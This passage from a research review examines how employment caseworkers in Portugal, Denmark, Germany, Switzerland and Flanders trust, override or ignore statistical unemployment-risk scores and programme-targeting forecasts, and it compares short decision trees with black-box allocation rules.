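Some of what caseworkers do would not appear in a longer study either. The main measure counts only full-time work, so a parent who finds the part-time job they wanted counts the same as someone who finds nothing. The 195 people who declined coaching had very poor prospects, and judged by need, their caseworkers were wrong to let them decline. To follow the tool, the caseworkers would have had to make them attend or report them for a possible cut in benefit.

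## Portugal, Denmark and Germany: why caseworkers trust or ignore a score

Rambjer could explain only some of the Swedish overrides, because caseworkers did not have to give a reason for the most common kind. Researchers in Portugal, Denmark and Germany have studied caseworkers' reasons more directly. A caseworker may keep a score because they believe it, because they have stopped thinking about it, or because changing it takes too much effort, and the agency's records look the same in all three cases.

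### Portugal: showing caseworkers the reasons

Portugal's employment agency, the IEFP, uses a model to rate each person's risk of staying unemployed for 12 months or more as low, medium or high. Caseworkers then decide on programmes such as retraining or job-search training (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022, *Think About the Stakeholders First!*).

The tool explains its scores because of doubts about whether caseworkers understand simple models. Agencies often choose such models because staff can interpret them, but De Troya, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting, Explaining, and Understanding Risk of Long-Term Unemployment*, found that Portuguese caseworkers might not understand even a simple model. In that case, choosing one makes predictions less accurate, which harms people at risk, without helping caseworkers understand the scores. They proposed a more complex model with an explanation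 of each score. This is a strong argument against a regression with dozens of weights, but probably not against a rule with two or three questions.

The explanations come from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. If the average risk is 30% and one person's score is 50%, SHAP might attribute the 20-point difference to age (+15), how the last job ended (+8) and recent work (−3).

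Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, tested whether such explanations help. The paper does not name the country, but its screenshots are in Portuguese and the tool works like the IEFP's. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 caseworkers in six job centres saw a risk score and a rating for each new client. They could keep or replace the rating, and they recorded their confidence in the final one from 1 to 5. In three of the centres, chosen at random, they also saw the six characteristics that mattered most to the score. In December 2021 the researchers checked which clients had stayed unemployed for a year.

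In the centres without explanations, caseworkers most consistently lowered the model's ratings for people with a college education. They also tended to lower them for recent students and people with a personal employment plan, and were slightly more inclined to raise them for people from outside Europe. The model tended to rate college-educated people as higher risk, which many caseworkers would find odd, and the screen did not explain why it might be true.

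The table covers 5,728 cases in which the model gave a high rating, and shows how the results changed when caseworkers saw the reasons for the rating. Its figures are calculated from the paper's regressions.

| | Caseworker kept the rating | Caseworker changed the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final ratings, college education not among the reasons | −2 points | +2 points |
| Correct final ratings, college education among the reasons | −7 points | −19 points |
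| Confidence (1 to 5), college education not among the reasons | no change | +0.10 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), college education among the reasons | +0.17 | −0.06 |

Explanations did little harm in most cases but considerable harm when they mentioned college education. Wan and colleagues think a surprising reason draws the caseworker's attention to one characteristic and away from the rest of the case.

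The caseworkers' doubts about graduates had some basis, though. In the centres without explanations, the ratings caseworkers changed were correct less often than those they kept. The gap was 43 percentage points when college education was not among the model's main reasons, but only 16 points when it was. With explanations, the gap for the college cases was about 28 points. So caseworkers seem to have known something useful about some graduates, and the explanations may have prompted them to override the model for the wrong ones. This comparison is only suggestive because caseworkers chose which ratings to change.

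The trial randomised only six job centres. Colleagues in one office share habits and a local labour market, so the results are less certain than the number of cases implies. The trial also continued into the first months of the pandemic, which affected who stayed unemployed.

Related reports found less harm from explanations. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations raised confidence slightly and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Bell and colleagues describe the effect on quality as somewhat negative. These accounts are compatible if most of the harm occurs where the explanation contradicts what caseworkers believe. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), examined how far caseworkers detached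 themselves from the decision or stayed attached to it, and concluded that a public agency cannot easily gain the benefits of data-driven decisions.

Bell and colleagues point out that the designers gave caseworkers explanations of the scores but did not consider the people being scored. Someone rated low risk who believes they need more help has as much reason as the caseworker to see the explanation.

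### Denmark: what caseworkers do not write down

Danish caseworkers have long had statistical profiling. *A Danish Profiling System* (2004) describes an early model for people in their first six months of unemployment. Körtner and Bonoli cite a report that caseworkers collectively renounced a Danish tool because they were uncomfortable having to justify decisions that went against it. If caseworkers must write a justification for rejecting a score but not for accepting it, they have a reason to accept it even when they don't believe it or, as in Denmark, to refuse the whole tool.

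For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 caseworkers and interviewed five who specialised in job placement to find out what caseworkers would want from AI. Documenting cases together and relying on one another's notes was a large part of how caseworkers reached decisions. A score that one caseworker sees for one client does little to support this shared work. Caseworkers saw value in AI that would strengthen their arguments, for instance when they had to persuade managers that a case needed extra money.

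Other Danish research helps explain why documentation mattered more to caseworkers than forecasts did. *Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024) reviewed nine studies, including one by Boulus-Rødje of a Danish job centre where caseworkers spent half their time gathering information from different systems. One caseworker kept a summary in Word for every client because the case system could not show several notes at once. A forecast would give caseworkers more to read, while software that brought the notes together would save them hours.

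In another study in the review, by Petersen and colleagues, Danish caseworkers found the official categories too crude and added facts of their own, such as that a person was mentally ill. They also judged people's character, intentions, reliability and good faith, and did not think a list could or should capture these judgements. They had moral views about which data it was acceptable to collect. Caseworkers therefore deliberately leave some of what they learn in conversation out of the record, and an agency cannot close that gap just by adding fields to a form. Pressing them to record more might improve the forecast but also make the file more intrusive.

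The caseworkers in that study doubted that anyone or anything should predict a person's future, so better accuracy would not answer their objection. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* describes an algorithm, being tested in several municipalities, that used data such as sex, age, income, ethnicity and illness to flag people at higher risk of long unemployment. The researchers argued that a job is not the only relevant goal for people out of work, and so should not be the algorithm's only goal. A caseworker whose client first needs treatment or a stable home may accept the forecast but not find it useful.

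Profiling continued in Denmark despite the resistance. A law in force since January 2020 lets the employment minister set rules for a national digital profiling tool, which job centres and unemployment insurance funds can use. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *klage til ligebehandlingsnaevnet* ("complaint to the Equal Treatment Board"), the law was meant to clarify the legal basis. The complaint quotes the minister assuring parliament that the tool was an aid for the caseworker and the citizen, made no automatic decisions and had no direct influence on benefits.

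Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues later examined the tool in dialogue with the Danish agency in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*. The formal documentation did not match the code that tuned the model, so a caseworker who read it could have learned something false. The model also relied on people's own estimates of how long it would take them to find a job. These estimates may be good predictors, but a caseworker could get them by asking. They also report that the model used a variable for origin, which the Flemish agency left out.

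### Germany: other people's forecasts, and expectations of AI

German caseworkers judge people's prospects themselves, so researchers there could ask what a model would add. *Predicting Re-employment* (van den Berg et al., 2023) compares three forecasts for the same newly unemployed people. The people estimated their own chance of finding work within six months, their caseworkers answered yes or no to whether they expected it, and a random forest made a prediction from administrative records. The people and their caseworkers sometimes had information that the random forest had missed. Any ranking of the three puts caseworkers at a disadvantage, however, because a yes or no contains less detail than a percentage.

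The Fribourg pilot avoided this problem because the model and the caseworkers both forecast a number of days. The model's forecasts were 65 days too short on average, against 82 for the caseworkers' forecasts. But Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found that the model was worse at predicting who would be unemployed longer than others. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, against 3.3% for the caseworkers. Both figures are poor, and Fribourg caseworkers had good reason to pay little attention to the model.

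The German agency's research institute has also interviewed caseworkers about AI before building it. *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that would match unemployed people to vacancies. The project follows an approach called "Embedded Ethics and Social Sciences", in which ethicists and practitioners take part in the design from the start. The interviews, which were part of this approach, pointed to a need to combine efficiency with keeping the trust of the people being served. Caseworkers depend on unemployed people to tell the truth about their health or their last job, and people may say less if they think a computer will use the information to judge them.

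Bauer and colleagues argue that their approach strengthens human oversight and shared decisions. This is plausible, but they were involved in the project and the tool is a prototype. In the interviews, caseworkers described what they expect of such a tool, but the Portuguese trial suggests that they may behave differently once they have a score on the screen.

### What recurs in nine studies

Sirman-Winkler and colleagues searched five databases, found 2,893 different articles and kept nine for their review. All nine used interviews, observation or workshops, and together they covered Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The review is a draft, but it is useful for seeing which findings recur across countries.

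Digital tools added to caseworkers' paperwork, although agencies had introduced them to save time. Caseworkers searched scattered files, entered data and built workarounds like the Word summaries. However, several of the nine studies are about case-management systems, dashboards or online self-service rather than risk scores, so there is better evidence that computer systems create work than that scores do. A tool such as the Flemish one can calculate scores from existing records without extra typing.

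How much caseworkers used the tools also depended on whether they accepted them. In France, Delpierre and colleagues found that some caseworkers ignored the profiling tool and entered the data afterwards, some used it to check their own diagnosis, and some left most of the diagnosis to it. Older caseworkers with civil-service status were more reluctant than younger recruits. The French agency stopped using the word "profiling" because it caused tension. It also began to show which variables contributed to a score, which one caseworker welcomed and a manager hoped would persuade more colleagues to accept the tool.

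The Portuguese results suggest that agencies should not confuse such acceptance with better decisions. Part of the French change also came from recruitment. New caseworkers got nine days of training, which mostly covered the computer systems and included no human or social sciences. They may use the tool more because they have less expertise of their own to weigh against its results.

VIVE's *Profilering af ledige*, a Danish review of profiling abroad, reported that caseworkers in Sweden and Germany had more education and a stronger background in social work than those in Australia and Ireland, which seemed to affect how useful they found the tools. Caseworkers in Australia and Ireland also resisted profiling less, possibly because it took place separately from their own work and reduced their autonomy less. An agency could therefore avoid resistance by keeping caseworkers away from the score,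 but they could then no longer correct it.

The review found that caseworkers' discretion moved to other parts of the job. Swedish caseworkers lost influence over some decisions but gained a role in helping people who could not manage the online services. A Danish caseworker described having "artistic freedom" in interpreting categories, and in Germany caseworkers decided how far technology affected the interview. The altered answers in Poland and altered inputs in Sweden fit the same pattern. These changes are harder to supervise than an official override, because an altered answer looks like a fact about the client.

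### Telling the reasons apart

Caseworkers who rarely override a score may agree with it, may accept it without comparing it with what they know, or may disagree but fear having to justify an override. Those who often override scores may have good reason to distrust them because they have information the model does not use, or they may simply dislike algorithms. Körtner and Bonoli cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

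An agency could separate most of these explanations by turning the Austrian comparison, in which caseworkers estimated people's chances of finding work themselves, into an experiment. In a hypothetical example, if caseworkers' estimates differed from the score in 400 cases, the agency could require a written reason for overriding the score in a randomly chosen half of them.

| | Reason required | No reason required |
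|---|---|---|
| Cases of disagreement | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 10 | 60 |
| Overrides that proved right | 8 | 36 |

Requiring caseworkers to give a reason prevented about 50 overrides. About 28 of these would have been right and 22 wrong, so the rule slightly reduced the agency's accuracy. If only 15 had been right, the rule would have improved it. As in Rambjer's study, the agency could judge this properly only if the override did not itself change the outcome, for instance by sending the person on a programme.

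In 140 of the cases without the duty, caseworkers gave up their own view although they were free to keep it. They may have had good reason to think the score more reliable, or they may have accepted it blindly. The agency could test this with training cases, for example by attaching a low-risk score to the file of someone who has been out of work for four years and has no qualifications. A caseworker who accepts that score has not weighed it against the file.

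The existing studies contain parts of this experiment. In Fribourg, caseworkers recorded their own forecast first. Arni and Körtner concluded that fear of blame influenced the caseworkers' later decisions, because they met people with favourable forecasts again sooner. In Portugal, caseworkers recorded their final ratings and confidence but made no estimate before seeing the score, so the trial cannot show how many people they would have rated differently without it. The only evidence from Poland is that caseworkers overrode the score in fewer than 4% of cases and had to justify doing so, which could reflect either blind acceptance or fear.

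Transcripts of staff discussions can also help show why caseworkers trust or ignore a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed such transcripts from American child welfare staff, who disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This seems sensible, since a middling score gives them little information, and an override rate would not have revealed the pattern. But people may be reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they fear blame, so transcripts are better evidence of their reasoning than of that fear.

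To have good reasons for distrusting a score, caseworkers also need to find out when they were wrong. The Portuguese caseworkers got no feedback on their ratings. Wan and colleagues recommend showing them where they and the model each went wrong, and explaining why the model links a degree to a higher risk. Without feedback, a caseworker who lowers a graduate's rating never learns whether that person was still out of work a year later, and has no better basis for judging the next graduate.

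## Switzerland: a randomised trial of predicted programme effects

The risk scores in Portugal and Denmark forecast how likely a person was to stay unemployed, but they did not show the caseworker which programme to offer. In 2005 Switzerland tested software that forecast how much work each person would find after each available programme. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports the trial, in which a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers could see the forecasts.

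Economists call this approach targeting. A profiling model estimates one outcome for a person with characteristics X, namely the outcome without a programme, E[Y⁰ | X]. A targeting system estimates the outcome for every option r, including "no programme" (r = 0), and recommends the option with the highest value:

r*(X) = the r that maximises E[Yʳ | X]

The programme effect g in the first section's allocation rule is the difference between E[Yʳ | X] and E[Y⁰ | X]. Targeting can help most where programmes differ a lot and a person's risk is a poor predictor of what they would gain.

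### Why the Swiss government tried it

Lechner and Smith had studied how Swiss caseworkers assigned unemployed people to programmes in 1998, using benefit and social security records to compare similar people who had gone on different programmes. The published version of their paper, *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005), reports that people found work about as often under the caseworkers' choices as they would have under random assignment. Statistical rules based on people's recorded characteristics would have done substantially better, even with the same number of places available. This gain is calculated, because nobody had assigned people by those rules.

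One possible reason, according to Lechner and Smith (2003), is that the federal government set strict minimum numbers of participants for each programme, so caseworkers may have assigned people to programmes to fill places. Swiss caseworkers, like the Portuguese ones, got little feedback on their choices, because each saw a limited number of clients and usually lost track of them once they left the register.

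### Two earlier attempts in North America

Canada's employment ministry began building the Service and Outcome Measurement System (SOMS) in 1994. Its database combined 19 sets of records and covered more than ten million clients (Colpitts and Smith, *Targeting Reemployment Services in Canada*, 2002). SOMS used a regression that linked outcomes such as earnings to people's characteristics and the programmes they had already attended. To predict the effect of a course on one person, the software added the course to their record, recalculated the outcome and took the difference.

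The weak early models mentioned in the first section were only part of the reason Canada never used the system. The ministry tested a prototype with staff shortly after the government announced 25,000 job cuts, 5,000 of them in the ministry. Most participants could imagine using a refined version, but about a third feared that it would replace them. The system's original name, Client Monitoring System, also hurt its reception. By early 2000 the developers had made the predictions much more precise, but the ministry deleted the database that May because the privacy commissioner was concerned about how much personal data it held. Behncke and colleagues date the deletion to 2002.

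In the United States, Georgia's Frontline Decision Support System was meant to rank more than 20 services for each client. In *A Frontline Decision Support System for Georgia Career Centers*, Eberts and O'Leary (2002) divided clients into five groups by employability and tried to estimate each service's effect within each group, but the samples were too small. Among benefit claimants in Atlanta, they could estimate at most 6 of 21 effects with any precision in any one group. The software therefore ranked services by the share of their users who later found steady work.

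That share does not measure a programme's effect, because a service can rank high by attracting people who would have found work anyway. Sorting clients into five groups removes only part of this problem. Eberts and O'Leary report that the two methods gave nearly identical rankings, but this is weak reassurance because most of the estimated effects were so imprecise.

Georgia tested the software in two centres. According to *Frontline Decision Support System (FDSS) prototype deployed*, a notice from the Upjohn Institute, which developed the software, the state then suspended the project for reasons that had little to do with the forecasts. A recession brought a rush of benefit claims while the state was changing its computer systems, staff worked nights and weekends to keep up, and new senior managers had other priorities. Nobody evaluated the software's effect on employment.

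### What the Swiss caseworkers saw

Behncke and colleagues built the Swiss forecasts from the records of 460,442 people aged 25 to 55 who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. The data included monthly work histories going back to 1990, earnings, education, languages and the caseworker's rating of employability. They used data on past participants to estimate how people with given characteristics had fared after each kind of programme.

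Although the Swiss data were unusually rich, caseworkers may have acted on information missing from the records, as in Rambjer's Swedish data. This would distort the estimates. Smith, commenting on the Canadian system, called correcting for all such factors a "tall order" even in an evaluation of a single service.

The outcome was how many of the next 12 months a person would spend in stable work, defined as jobs lasting at least three months. A caseworker who opened a client's forecast saw a list like this one.

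| If the person starts this now | Expected months of stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme | 6.7 |
| Job-search or personality course | 2.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in their occupation | 5.7 |
| Employment programme (subsidised temporary work) | 3.0 |

A profiling tool would have estimated only the first row. "No programme" meant none for now, so the caseworker could still choose one later. The software marked in green the options that were statistically among the best, in this case "no programme" and the computer course. Caseworkers could choose any option but were advised to pick a green one, with a slight preference for the highest number. The software updated the forecasts every two weeks, because the best time to start a course may change as unemployment goes on.

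### Who could see the forecasts

The trial ran from May or June to December 2005 in 21 employment offices in and around Basel, Bern, Zürich, St Gallen and Geneva. Within each office, the researchers randomly assigned regular caseworkers either to have access to the forecasts (146 in all) or to a comparison group (137). They did not randomise clients, because a caseworker with forecasts for some clients might have applied the lessons to the rest, and there were too few offices to randomise by office.

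The software made forecasts for 18,713 clients in the first group. The researchers also calculated forecasts for the 16,677 clients in the comparison group but kept them hidden, to check how often caseworkers would choose the recommended programme without knowing what it was.

The draw left out caseworkers who had said beforehand that they did not want to take part, so the trial excluded some of the strongest opponents. The trial had the most problems in Geneva, where offices were also testing a separate profiling tool, managers seem to have moved caseworkers around after the draw, and caseworkers with access opened the forecasts for less than 1% of their clients on average. Behncke and colleagues left Geneva out of most of their analysis, and the results below exclude it.

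### Choices that did not change

Within 90 days, 12% of clients in each group had received the option with the highest forecast. Clients who started no programme were counted as receiving the "no programme" option. If receiving any option from the best set counts as following the advice, the share was 29% in each group.

The 12% match rate overstates the agreement between the software and the caseworkers. Given how often each picked each option, about 12% of choices would have matched the first recommendation even if caseworkers had ignored the forecasts.

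Caseworkers opened the forecasts for only 37% of the clients in the first group, which could have hidden an effect. If opening a forecast made a caseworker 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, the two groups would differ by only 3.7 points. Behncke and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference between the groups by the share of clients whose forecasts caseworkers had opened. This is valid because caseworkers could not open forecasts for clients in the comparison group, and an unopened forecast presumably changed nothing. The estimated effect was still zero for people already registered when the trial began, and slightly negative but not statistically significant for those who registered later.

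Zürich was a partial exception. Among people there who went on a programme by the end of 2006, the programme matched the first recommendation in 34% of cases with access to the forecasts and 27% without. But this comparison leaves out everyone who got no programme, and the forecasts might have influenced who got one. It is also one favourable result among dozens of comparisons.

The researchers followed clients for at least a year and found no clear or significant effect on employment. They did not publish the figures, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the trial could have missed.

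### Why the caseworkers did not follow the advice

Caseworkers' choices differed from the software's, which rules out the explanation that they already knew what it predicted. The table shows how often the software's first choice was a programme of some kind, and how often caseworkers with access to the software had sent clients on one by the end of 2006.

| | Software's first choice was a programme | Caseworker sent the person on a programme |
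|---|---|---|
| Basel | 79% | 31% |
| Bern | 90% | 35% |
| St Gallen | 88% | 38% |
| Zürich | 92% | 30% |

Following the software's first choice in every case would have required more than two and a half times as many participants. The software ignored programme costs and the number of places, whereas the rules that Lechner and Smith tested had kept within the places available. Some caseworkers may have had no programme places to offer.

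Distrust is harder to measure because the trial recorded what caseworkers did, not what they believed. About 15% of those with access never opened a forecast, and use declined during the trial. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers either ignored the software or were too confident in their own experience. The second explanation holds only if the forecasts were better than the caseworkers' choices, which the trial did not show. The screen also displayed months and colours but no reasons for the forecasts. Swiss researchers have since tried to turn such forecasts into short decision trees that caseworkers can read.

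Caseworkers had some reason to doubt the forecasts. Earlier evaluations had found modest or even negative effects for many Swiss programmes, yet the software ranked a programme first for nearly nine people in ten. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates can produce this result by itself. If seven options, including "no programme", were equally good, random error would put "no programme" first about one time in seven, or 14%. In the three regions with seven options, the actual share was between 8% and 12%. The first recommendations may still have been sound, but many could have reflected random error.

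The software did signal this uncertainty, since a long list of green options meant that the forecasts could not separate them. The researchers also randomly varied the strictness of the statistical test behind the colours, and this did not seem to affect behaviour. The apparent precision of the advice therefore probably mattered little, although more accurate forecasts might have persuaded caseworkers over time. The options were also broad, because the researchers grouped Switzerland's 43 official programme types into a handful to have enough past participants in each. Körtner and Bonoli argue that such categories are of limited use to a caseworker choosing a particular course.

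Caseworkers also had no incentive to follow the advice, and some had other aims. Behncke and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for clients with low qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation. Another 35% named long-term reintegration and 25% a rapid return to work, which is what the law emphasises. The tool forecast only work over the next 12 months, which was not the main concern of many caseworkers. Behncke and colleagues recommend paying bonuses for compliance during a pilot, but their trial did not test this. Swedish caseworkers, who needed a committee's approval for one kind of override, followed their tool far more often, though it gave simpler advice.

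Caseworkers may also have avoided the forecasts because they feared losing autonomy. The trial left them full discretion, but they may have worried that a successful pilot would lead to binding recommendations. The Canadian focus groups provide direct evidence of such fears. The Swiss data cannot show whether fear played a part, because caseworkers would have left the forecasts unopened whether they feared the software or found it useless.

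### Testing an offer and testing an allocation

The trial tested the effect of offering caseworkers forecasts, giving them an hour's introduction and letting them decide. Hardly anyone got a different programme as a result, a useful but discouraging finding for agencies planning the same approach. This also means the trial does not show whether the recommended programmes would have helped people.

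The average gain in such a trial equals the share of people whose programme changes multiplied by the average gain from a change. In this invented example, either the forecasts are good and switching to the recommended programme adds a month of work, or the forecasts are worthless.

| Share of people whose programme changes | Average gain if forecasts are good | Average gain if forecasts are worthless |
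|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 days | 0 days |
| 5% | 1.5 days | 0 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 0 days |
| 100% | 30 days | 0 days |

The Swiss trial was in or near the top row, where good and worthless forecasts give the same result. Its finding of no effect on employment is therefore not evidence against targeting, and the trial did not test Lechner and Smith's calculation.

To test an allocation method, an agency has to ensure that the method changes which programmes people get. It could assign a random half of its clients to their recommended programmes and leave the other half to their caseworkers, keeping the number of places the same. A pilot in Michigan came closer to this by comparing statistical assignment of welfare recipients to employment services with random assignment. An evaluation cited by Behncke and colleagues found that the statistical method improved employment cost-effectively.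 Random assignment is normally easier to improve on than caseworkers' choices, although Lechner and Smith found that caseworkers in Switzerland did no better than random assignment.

In a binding trial, caseworkers could not use what they learned in the interview, and some people would have to attend a course that their caseworker thought wrong for them. In his comment on the Canadian system, Smith proposed a milder method, in which the software would permanently vary some of its recommendations at random. Nobody would go without a service, and the agency could compare similar people who had received different advice. This would gradually improve the forecasts, but only if caseworkers followed at least some of the advice.

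## Flanders, Switzerland and Catalonia: short rules against black-box models

A short decision tree could give caseworkers the reasons that were missing from the Swiss forecasts of 2005. In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) built a short tree and a black-box rule from the same Flemish records and estimated how much time in work each would produce. Lechner had helped run the Swiss trial, and Bollens works for VDAB, the Flemish agency.

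They followed about 60,000 people who had lost a job between December 2014 and June 2016, and looked at three kinds of training.

| Training | Average length | Participants | Average effect on time in work over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational course | 3.8 months | 1,305 | +3.4 months |
| Long vocational course | 7.2 months | 1,220 | +1.0 month |
| Orientation (choosing an occupation) | about 1 month | 1,115 | −1.4 months |

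People look for work less while they are on a course, so every programme starts with a loss. Orientation did not make up the loss within 30 months, partly because 45% of participants went on to another programme within three months.

### Estimating one person's gain

A causal forest predicts how much a programme changes an outcome, such as months in work, whereas an ordinary random forest predicts the outcome itself. Cockx and colleagues used a version of the causal forest that Lechner had developed.

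1. Take past clients' records, with their characteristics, the programme each one took (if any) and the months they worked afterwards. Give people who took no programme an artificial start date, and drop those who had already left unemployment by then.
2. Draw two-thirds of the records at random.
3. Split them into ever smaller groups with yes-or-no questions, as in an ordinary random forest, but prefer questions that separate people who gain a lot from people who gain little, and questions that make participants and non-participants within a group more alike.
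4. In each final group, subtract the average months worked by non-participants from the average for participants.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results for each person.

In an invented example, the first tree puts a 40-year-old woman in a group where participants worked 19 months and the others 13, a gain of 6 months. In the next two trees, the gains in her groups are 2 and 7 months. Her estimated programme effect is the average of the three gains, 5 months.

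The estimate is right only if participants and non-participants in a group differ in nothing else that affects their chances of work. Cockx and colleagues had no experiment, so they checked this with a placebo test. They estimated the "effect" of a course on a person's chances of work during a spell of unemployment years before the person took it. A course cannot change the past, so any effect would have revealed a hidden difference between the groups. They found effects close to zero. However, the test could include only people who had already been unemployed in Flanders between 2008 and 2014, so it provides little evidence about recent immigrants, who turned out to matter most.

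Individual estimates are also much less certain than averages. Nearly all the estimated effects of the short course were positive, but only about a third were statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Two ways to hand out the places

The simplest black-box rule gives everyone the option with the highest estimate. It would have put 97% of people on a short vocational course, although only about 6% had got a training place of any kind. Cockx and colleagues therefore kept the number of places in each programme fixed. Starting from the actual allocation, the computer swapped pairs of people between programmes if the two would do better in total, until it found no more such pairs. The agency could tell someone who lost a place only that the estimates favoured somebody else.

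An algorithm builds the short rule from the same estimates. It searches for the set of questions that splits people into groups so that the total gain is highest when everyone in a group gets the same option. If a programme would get more people than it has places, the algorithm moves a whole group to its next best option, starting with the group for which the choice matters least. Cockx and colleagues fitted one decision tree with three questions per person and one with four.

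The table compares the results for people whose programme would change with their results under the actual allocation. Under the priority rules, everyone first claims their best option, and the priority applies only where places run out.

| Rule | Time in work | Time unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | +0.9% | −0.1% |
| Priority for the most past unemployment | +6.6% | −2.5% |
| Priority for the worst prospects without a programme | +9.9% | −3.6% |
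| Tree with three questions | +15.0% | −4.2% |
| Tree with four questions | +14.6% | −6.7% |
| Black-box rule | +19.3% | −8.0% |

VDAB's caseworkers had done no better than random assignment, and Lechner and Smith had found the same in Switzerland. One reason may be that VDAB judged its caseworkers by how many participants found work after a course, which rewards picking people who would have found work anyway.

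The three-question tree achieved 70% of the black-box gain if work and unemployment were added together, 78% if only work counted and 52% if only unemployment counted. Adding a fourth question raised the combined figure to 78%. Giving priority to people with the worst prospects, which is close to needs-based allocation, achieved about half of the black-box gain.

The 19.3% gain amounts to about three extra months of work for roughly one person in ten, so the average effect is small. Across all the unemployed people in the study, average time in work rises from 16.1 to 16.4 months, or to 16.3 with the three-question tree.

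Cockx and colleagues also seem to have scored the rules with the same estimates they used to build them. This overstates the gains from both rules, but probably more for the black-box rule, which picks out individual high estimates, including those that are high by chance. The tree averages over large groups, where such errors mostly cancel out. The short rule may therefore lose less than 30% of the gain.

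### The three questions

The tree reads as follows.

- Aged 28 or under: no training.
- Over 28 and born in an eastern EU country:
  - worked in Belgium for more than nine of the past 24 months: long vocational course
  - worked there for nine months or less: short vocational course
- Over 28 and born anywhere else, including Belgium:
  - speaks no Dutch: orientation
  - speaks some Dutch: no training

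A 35-year-old woman who was born in Romania and has worked in Belgium for five months would get a short vocational course, because she is over 28, was born in the eastern EU and has worked in Belgium for less than nine months. A 52-year-old man from Ghent who lost his job when his factory closed would get no training, because he is over 28, was not born in the eastern EU and speaks Dutch.

A jobseeker assigned to "no training" could still benefit from a course. The estimated gain from a short vocational course was 2.8 months for people born in Belgium, against 5.8 months for people born in the eastern EU. He doesn't get a place because places are scarce and others are expected to gain more, and a caseworker would have to tell him so.

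### What a reader can check

A caseworker can apply the tree in a minute and notice when a fact is wrong. This matters in Flanders because VDAB's records of a person's jobs begin only when they first register as unemployed. A Polish-born welder who has worked in Antwerp for 12 years and loses his first job would appear to have no Belgian experience, and the tree would assign him to the wrong course. He could spot the mistake by reading the rule. Under the black-box rule, the same error would affect his estimate, but neither he nor his caseworker could tell how.

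The four-question tree has a flaw that anyone can see. For one group of older people, the choice between a long vocational course and no training depends on whether they became unemployed in December 2014, the first month in the data. That date is irrelevant to anyone who registers later, so an official who read the tree would remove the question. The black-box rule may contain similar flaws, but nobody could find them by reading it.

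The tree shows that people born in the eastern EU get the vocational courses, but the claim that they gain most comes from a forest of 1,000 trees that no caseworker can follow. The claim also rests on few people, since the shares that Cockx and colleagues report imply that only about 50 people born in the eastern EU took the short course and fewer than 45 took the long one. The placebo test could not include the newest arrivals, so an agency would need much better evidence before it gave this group every vocational place.

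### What speaks against three questions

The most obvious objection to the tree is that it ignores almost everything about a person. The man from Ghent may have a trade that no longer exists, and a particular training course might suit him perfectly, but the same may be true of many others whom the tree treats as identical to him. The black-box rule uses more of his record, but not what he would tell a caseworker. Letting caseworkers override the tree could help, although the Swedish evidence gives little reason to expect that they would pick the right cases.

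Birthplace is also decisive in the three-question tree. People born in Belgium held 66% of the places on short vocational courses and 77% on long ones, while people born in the eastern EU held 3–4%. Under the tree, people born in the eastern EU would hold all of these places. Cockx and colleagues doubt that using birthplace and knowledge of Dutch would be legally or politically acceptable.

The black-box rule has the same problem. Birthplace and language were among the characteristics that mattered most in the causal forest, so a rule built on its estimates would also tend to give more places to immigrants, but the public would be less likely to notice. If using birthplace is wrong, it is wrong in both rules, though people may well find the printed one more offensive. Unlike the tree, the black-box rule can give a place to a Belgian-born person with an unusually high estimate.

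Cockx and colleagues point out that an agency could forbid certain characteristics and have the computer find the best tree without them. They did not try this, so it is unknown how much worse a Flemish tree would perform without birthplace and language. The loss could be large, since these were the only two characteristics for which they found clear differences in the total effect over 30 months.

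A published rule may also change people's behaviour. Nobody can change their age or birthplace, but in this tree a person who learns a little Dutch loses the claim to orientation. The incentive to keep that claim is small when orientation is a month-long course with a negative average effect. It would be larger if the same answer about Dutch led to a wage subsidy or a long course that people wanted.

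The limits on places in each kind of training matter more than the choice between a tree and a black box. When Cockx and colleagues kept the total number of places fixed but let the tree assign any kind of training, it assigned only short vocational courses. People whose programme changed would have spent an estimated 24.2% more time in work and 19.4% less time unemployed, a better result than the black-box rule achieved with the existing mix. VDAB might gain more by offering different courses than by sorting people better, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the courses and assumes that short courses would work as well if VDAB ran nearly three times as many.

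### Swiss records: no gain with the existing places

Trees did less well on more recent Swiss data. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) used a similar causal forest to study people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015. The main sample was 113,329 Swiss citizens and immigrants with permanent residence.

Only the temporary wage subsidy clearly increased work in the third year, by 0.74 months. It tops up the pay of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their benefit. Basic courses, such as training in job applications, reduced work by 0.13 months, and the other programmes had no clear effect.

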